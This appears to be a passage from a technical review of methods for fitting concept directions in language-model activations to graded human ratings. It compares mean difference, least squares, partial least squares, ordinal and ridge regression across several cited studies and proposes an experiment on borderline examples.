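A limited search found no experiment that replaces clear examples of a graded concept with borderline ones in increasing shares and measures the effect on the direction. For a plain mean difference, researchers can calculate how far the direction would turn at any share without a new experiment, using the average activations of the clear positive, clear negative and borderline examples. Lu and colleagues already had all three kinds of average for the Assistant Axis, including those for the "somewhat role-playing" responses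 they left out. But only a test on graded examples can show whether the new direction is better. Politeness would suit such a test because thousands of requests already have five ratings each.

1. Set aside a test set that covers the whole scale, and collect a second one from a different source, with ratings made in the same way.
2. Divide the remaining borderline requests into those that raters agree are near the middle and those on which they split. Run the experiment separately for each kind, because only disputed requests should bring in an ambiguity component.
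3. Build training sets of a fixed size, such as 400 requests per side, and replace 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the clear requests with borderline ones. Do this in both sets at random, in the positive set only, in the negative set only, and in both sets according to the side of neutral.
4. As a control, remove the same numbers of clear requests without replacing them. This shows how much of any change comes from having fewer clear examples.
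5. Compute each direction as a mean difference, with and without a covariance correction, and by logistic regression and an SVM at several strengths of regularisation.
6. Repeat every condition with at least 20 random draws. Compare the turn at each share with the angles between directions from different draws of clear requests, to see whether it exceeds sampling noise.
7. Calculate the rank correlation between scores and ratings in the middle half of the scale, on both test sets. Repeat this among requests of similar length and formality, and check the order of pairs rewritten to differ only in politeness.

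The researchers should choose the regularisation on separate validation requests and treat how well a direction separates the extremes as a secondary result. With 400 requests in the middle half, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so they should compare two directions on the same requests and resample those requests to estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

A change in the direction would count as a correction if it improved the ordering of borderline examples on both test sets and in the matched comparisons. An improvement on only the first test set would suggest that the direction had picked up something particular to that set's source. If randomly assigning borderline examples to the positive and negative sets changed the SVM direction but not the mean-difference direction, the likely cause would be a few requests near the boundary. If no assignment improved the ordering,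 the path through the borderline examples might be too curved for any single direction to capture, or two labels might be too coarse to find the right direction.

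## Fitting the direction to graded ratings instead

Sorting borderline examples into two classes discards most of the information in their ratings. In the earlier quarter-circle case, putting examples of *z* = 0.5 into either class still left the direction far from the one that recovers *z* exactly. A regression fitted to the ratings themselves finds that direction, and it needs only one example rated 0.5 besides the two extremes.

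### What each method assumes about spacing

Least-squares regression looks for the direction *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w \cdot a_i - b\big)^2$$

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of example *i* and *y*ᵢ is its rating. The result is a fitted direction with scores in the units of the ratings. The method treats all steps on the rating scale as equally large, so moving from 10 to 20 should change the score as much as moving from 50 to 60.

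For the eight requests in the politeness example, least squares gives (15.8, 6.3), compared with (4, 2) for the mean difference. The weight on formality relative to that on the first number falls only from 0.50 to 0.40. "The undersigned requires the file by noon" still gets a predicted rating of 69 instead of 50, almost as high as the apologetic request at 72. The fit also can't correct the order of the three ordinary requests. Their activations, (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), lie on a line in that order, but their ratings are 50, 30 and 70, so no single direction can rank them correctly.

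Partial least squares (PLS) builds its prediction from a few directions, called components, chosen for how strongly the scores along them vary together with the ratings. The first component is proportional to

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})\,a_i$$

where *ȳ* is the average rating. If there are only two labels, this is the mean difference, apart from its length. PLS therefore extends the mean difference to graded ratings. Examples far from the average rating count most, and an example with exactly the average rating contributes nothing. For the eight requests, the first component is (380, 180), about one degree from the mean difference. Later components fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, and using all of them gives the least-squares answer. PLS also treats the steps of the scale as equal.

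Ordinal regression drops that assumption. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* argues for it with the example of people rating how present they feel in a virtual space. They may readily move from 3 to 4 but reserve 5 for exceptional systems. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) therefore recommends modelling a hidden continuous quantity with cut-points between the ratings. In the common ordered logit version, the probability of a rating of *k* or lower is

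$$P(y \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_k - w \cdot a)}}$$

The regression learns the cut-points *μ* along with the direction. If the cut-points are −2, 0, 1 and 4 on a five-point scale, a text with a score of 2 has a 61% chance of a rating of 4 and a 12% chance of a 5. As *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) notes, the model assumes nothing about the distances between levels. It still uses one direction for the whole scale, so it can't order the ratings correctly if the activations move one way and then back as the ratings rise.

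### Measured quantities as ratings

The earliest of these studies, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018), used measurements instead of human ratings. The researchers examined which features of cell nuclei influenced a network that detects breast cancer. Nuclei vary continuously in size, so sorting images by whether they show "large nuclei" makes little sense. Instead, the researchers measured features such as area and texture in 300 image patches and used least squares to find the direction in which each measurement increased.

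A poor fit also indicated that a direction might be meaningless. For one shape measure, the Euler coefficient, *R*² averaged almost zero and varied widely between runs, so Graziani and colleagues concluded that its directions might be random.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares (PLS) to study how Llama 2 13B represents facts such as birth years and populations. For each of six properties, they took activations for 1,000 well-known people or places and fitted them to the number the model gave when asked. Seven components explained 91% of the variation in birth years. The best fits for the other properties explained at least 79%, except for elevation, at 43%. Most of the information lay in two or three components, so a single direction did not fully capture even a quantity as simple as a year.

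They then moved activations along single components. The unaltered model answered 1902 when asked when Karl Popper was born. Normalised coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 along the fifth birth-year component changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, so the year rose with the coefficient, but in uneven steps. As activations moved along the main population component, the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

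The component that best predicted birth years was not the one that changed them most consistently. Across properties, the rank correlation between the intervention coefficient and the model's answer averaged 0.85. The same interventions shifted answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since changing a birth year should usually change the year of death.

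### Opposite words, ratings, or both

In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) compared extreme-only and fitted directions on the same words. They used the ratings from the semantic projection study, such as animals by size and sports by danger, and ratings of about 1,200 words each for complexity and formality. They converted all ratings to standard deviations from the average.

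Their SEED method is the usual mean difference between opposite words. FIT uses only the ratings. For each rated word with vector *w*ᵢ and rating *y*ᵢ, it looks for a direction *f* that makes the projection proportional to the rating, with constants *c* and *b*:

$$J_f = \sum_i \big(w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b\big)^2$$

Three other methods combine the two sources. FIT+SW adds the opposite words to the rated words and gives them artificial ratings slightly beyond the highest and lowest real ones. FIT+SD adds a penalty for turning away from the SEED directions, the set *D*:

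$$J = \alpha J_f + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{d \in D} \big(1 - \cos(d, f)\big)$$

FIT+S does both. The best values of *α* for GloVe were low (0.02 for FIT+SD and 0.05 for FIT+S). A single averaged SEED direction worked better than several separate ones.

The researchers trained on four fifths of the words and tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Their main measure, extended pairwise rank accuracy, is the share of word pairs that the scores put in the right order. It counts pairs of two test words and pairs of one test word and one training word. They also report the mean squared error between predicted and actual ratings. The table gives both measures for the object properties, with the error in brackets.

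| Method | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.64 (over 1,000) | 0.64 (over 1,000) | 0.57 (over 1,000) |
| FIT | 0.54 (113.2) | 0.51 (417.4) | 0.51 (392.5) |
| FIT+SW | 0.53 (177.1) | 0.52 (597.4) | 0.51 (458.0) |
| FIT+SD | 0.65 (89.6) | 0.66 (115.0) | 0.60 (125.2) |
| FIT+S | 0.80 (0.7) | 0.71 (2.0) | 0.69 (1.9) |

Directions fitted to ratings alone did barely better than random order, and worse than ranking words by frequency, which reached 0.58. FIT+S was more accurate than SEED in all 50 combinations of category and property. It helped most where the opposite words had failed, with an average gain of 27.3 points in the fifth of combinations with the lowest SEED accuracy, compared with 1.7 in the fifth with the highest. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 for US states ranked by cost, but stayed at 0.87 for first names ranked by gender.

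SEED already did well on complexity and formality, and FIT+S did not clearly improve on it. With GloVe, accuracy fell from 0.74 with SEED to 0.72 with FIT+S for complexity, and from 0.73 to 0.69 for formality. With BERT, it rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for complexity and from 0.64 to 0.69 for formality.

### Why ratings alone can fail

Most of the object categories have 50 words, so each direction had about 40 for training. A GloVe vector has 300 dimensions, so least squares has 300 weights with which to fit about 40 ratings, and it can usually fit any ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, and FIT still matched them perfectly. Adding to the direction any vector perpendicular to the training words' vectors leaves those words' scores unchanged but can change the score of every new word.

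Heinzerling and Inui had 1,000 examples in 5,120 dimensions, enough dimensions to fit arbitrary numbers, but their fits to shuffled numbers failed because they used only a few components. Ridge regression instead penalises large weights. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses it to predict ratings of words and chooses the penalty by testing within the training data. Another option is to build a few directions from extreme examples only, then regress on the scores they give. *Context Matters* (2019) projected words onto 12 such feature directions and fitted weights to the 12 scores. This predicted people's similarity judgments better than regression on the original 100 dimensions did.

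Having too many dimensions doesn't fully explain FIT's poor results, however. Complexity and formality had more than 900 training words, three times the number of GloVe dimensions, yet FIT reached only 0.59 and 0.53. The loss function may be part of the problem. If the fitting procedure can choose *c* and *b* as well as *f*, it can bring the loss to zero for any ratings by shrinking all three to zero. Comparing FIT with ridge regression would show how much of its failure is due to ratings and how much to this loss.

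### How large the improvement is

Two features of the evaluation may make FIT+S look better than it is. With 50 words, 10 of them in the test set, there are 45 pairs of test words and 400 pairs of a test word and a training word. If a fitted direction matches its training words closely, even a poor guess for a test word will fall on the correct side of many of them. The table shows the effect on the extended accuracy if the ratings are normally distributed and the training words fit perfectly.

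| Scores given to test words | Accuracy among test words (%) | Extended accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, spread far wider than the ratings | 50 | 50 |
| Random, spread like the ratings | 50 | 65 |
| All very close to the average | 50 | 72 |
| Explaining 30% of the variance | 68 | 79 |

SEED gets no such help, because it doesn't use the training ratings. An uninformative method that places every test word near the average could therefore appear to beat SEED by 8 points overall, and by over 20 points in the combinations where SEED is at chance. FIT+S did learn something, since its squared error with GloVe was 0.7, and always predicting the average would give about 1. An error of 0.7 corresponds to the last row of the table. On this rough estimate, FIT+S would order about 68% of new pairs correctly, compared with 64% for SEED. Its advantage where SEED fails is probably real too, but smaller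 than 27 points.

The errors above 1,000 for SEED are also hard to trust. The researchers converted its scores to ratings with a linear regression on the training words, and such a regression should seldom do much worse than always predicting the average. Errors this large suggest that the conversion was unstable, perhaps because it divided by a slope near zero. With BERT and RoBERTa, even FIT+S had errors of about 2, twice that of predicting the average. The comparison would be much clearer if the paper reported accuracy only among test words and compared the errors with those of a constant guess.

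### Personality and ordered images

Researchers have since fitted directions to graded ratings in much larger models. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) studied the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on every trait, then put the explanations in prompts and recorded the activations. For each trait, they averaged the activations over all characters with the same score and fitted a direction by least squares.

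Averaging removes much of what is specific to each character, but it leaves few points to fit. With ten items per trait and five possible answers to each, there are at most 41 different scores. In thousands of dimensions, a regression can match 41 scores perfectly even if they are meaningless. Averaging also gives a rare extreme score the same weight as a common middle one.

The evidence for these directions therefore has to come from new inputs. Frising and Balcells showed that the directions cleanly separate adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. But this tests only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether fitting to graded scores made the directions more accurate at intermediate levels. The scores also came from Llama, the same model that produced the activations, so the directions could reflect how Llama rates extraversion rather than how people do.

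In a steering test, a direction fitted to graded ratings did not give smooth control over how extraverted the model's answers were. The model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering coefficient rose, its choices changed in unevenly spaced steps. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect.

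*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both images and text. The images showed faces in eight age groups, eyes with five grades of disease, photographs from five decades, and pictures of five levels of aesthetic quality. When the prompt explained the scale, linear probes predicted the levels with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.94. These correlations are slightly optimistic because they come from the layers that did best on the test images.

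The probes had separate weights for every level and picked the most probable one. This method doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced or in order, so it could work even if they lay on a curve. The high correlations therefore show that a model's activations contain the order, but not that one direction captures it. For eye disease, the correlation was 0.26 to 0.37 with a neutral prompt and about 0.76 with the explanatory one. Asking the model about the concept may therefore help more than a better way of computing the direction.

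Li and colleagues also steered the models towards the right answer. Averaged over the four image collections, steering along a class-difference direction gave 39 to 50% correct answers, depending on the model. Steering along a direction from a trained probe did better in all four models, at 42 to 57%, but reading the answer directly from the probe gave the right answer about 75% of the time.

### What the ratings cost

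Rating thousands of texts is expensive, but fitting a direction doesn't require many ratings of each one. Suppose that researchers can afford *B* judgements and collect *k* for each text. Let *u* be the variance in degree that the direction can't explain, and *r* the variance of a single rater's error. The sampling variance of the fitted direction is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{u + r/k}{B/k} = \frac{k\,u + r}{B}$$

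This is smallest when each text is rated once (*k* = 1). If texts are easy to get and raters' errors average out, rating 1,000 texts once is better than rating 200 texts five times. Test texts still need several ratings each, because a single rating can't show whether raters agree that a text expresses the concept moderately or disagree about how strongly it does.

Disagreement among raters also affects the direction itself. Least squares uses only the average rating, so it treats a comment that splits its raters like one they all find mildly offensive. Erk and Apidianaki limited this problem for complexity and formality by keeping only words with better than average agreement, but their results therefore cover only the less disputed words.

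A language model can supply ratings at much lower cost, but its ratings may measure something slightly different from human ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), people and a judge model rated how strongly a concept was present, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.548. People also agreed with each other only moderately, so the judge isn't responsible for the whole gap. A direction fitted to a judge's ratings should at least be tested on human ratings.

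A more serious problem is that regression can fit anything that correlates with the ratings in one collection. The language-proficiency probes of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan failed on new collections of essays for this reason. Of the 806 Italian essays in their data, only two were above the lower intermediate level, while only one of 488 English essays in another collection was below it. A probe could therefore predict ratings fairly well just by identifying the collection. The ratings also weren't equivalent across collections. One collection used the average of three raters' scores, another converted comparisons between pairs of essays into ratings, and a third gave each essay the level of its writer's course.

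The same study shows that the assumption about spacing matters little by comparison. The table averages the published agreement scores over seven models and all tested layers.

| Method | Same collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Essay, sentence and word length only | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Ordinal regression gained about 0.03 by letting the steps differ in size, but both methods lost about 0.22 when moved to a new collection. On new collections, the average least-squares probe did no better than a baseline that used only length. The published results for one model, Gemma, are identical for ordinal and logistic regression, which may be a copying error, but excluding Gemma changes the comparison little.

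Fitted weights can also be less stable than a mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed directions from separate halves of the same data. For English text in one model, the two mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.86, while the two logistic regression directions had a similarity of only 0.52. The logistic regressions were fitted to two classes, but a regression on ratings can fit noise in the sample in the same way.

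### Extremes with a small rated middle

A small rated set is most useful when it adjusts an extreme-only direction instead of replacing it. Ridge regression can do this by penalising the distance from the mean-difference direction *v*:

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w \cdot a_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda\,|w - \gamma v|^2$$

The constant *γ* converts the scores to the units of the ratings. With a very large *λ*, the direction stays at *v* and the ratings determine only *γ* and *b*, so a few dozen examples are enough to estimate them. With a smaller *λ*, the ratings also change the direction. Researchers should choose *λ* by how well the scores rank held-out rated examples. This method resembles FIT+S but does not have its degenerate solution.

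Fitting the direction to graded ratings is better when someone will act on differences between intermediate degrees of a concept, for example by setting a threshold between slightly and moderately dangerous requests. It is also worth the effort when the extreme examples share an incidental feature such as emphatic wording, or when the opposite of a concept is hard to define. With about 100 rated examples, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of roughly 0.08, enough to detect a direction that fails badly. Adjusting the direction reliably will usually take more examples, and they should vary in topic, length and source at every rating level.

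If the scores rank the rated examples correctly but space them wrongly, researchers can keep the direction and need only fit a rising curve from score to rating. If the ranking is still wrong after regression, as with the three ordinary requests, more ratings won't help, and researchers will need several directions or a nonlinear method.

Clear positive and negative examples are enough when the task involves only clear cases, such as separating obvious insults from ordinary messages, or when the aim is to push a model towards one end of the concept and someone checks its output directly. They are also the sensible starting point when raters can't agree on a scale, because a regression on their ratings would fit their disagreement along with the concept.
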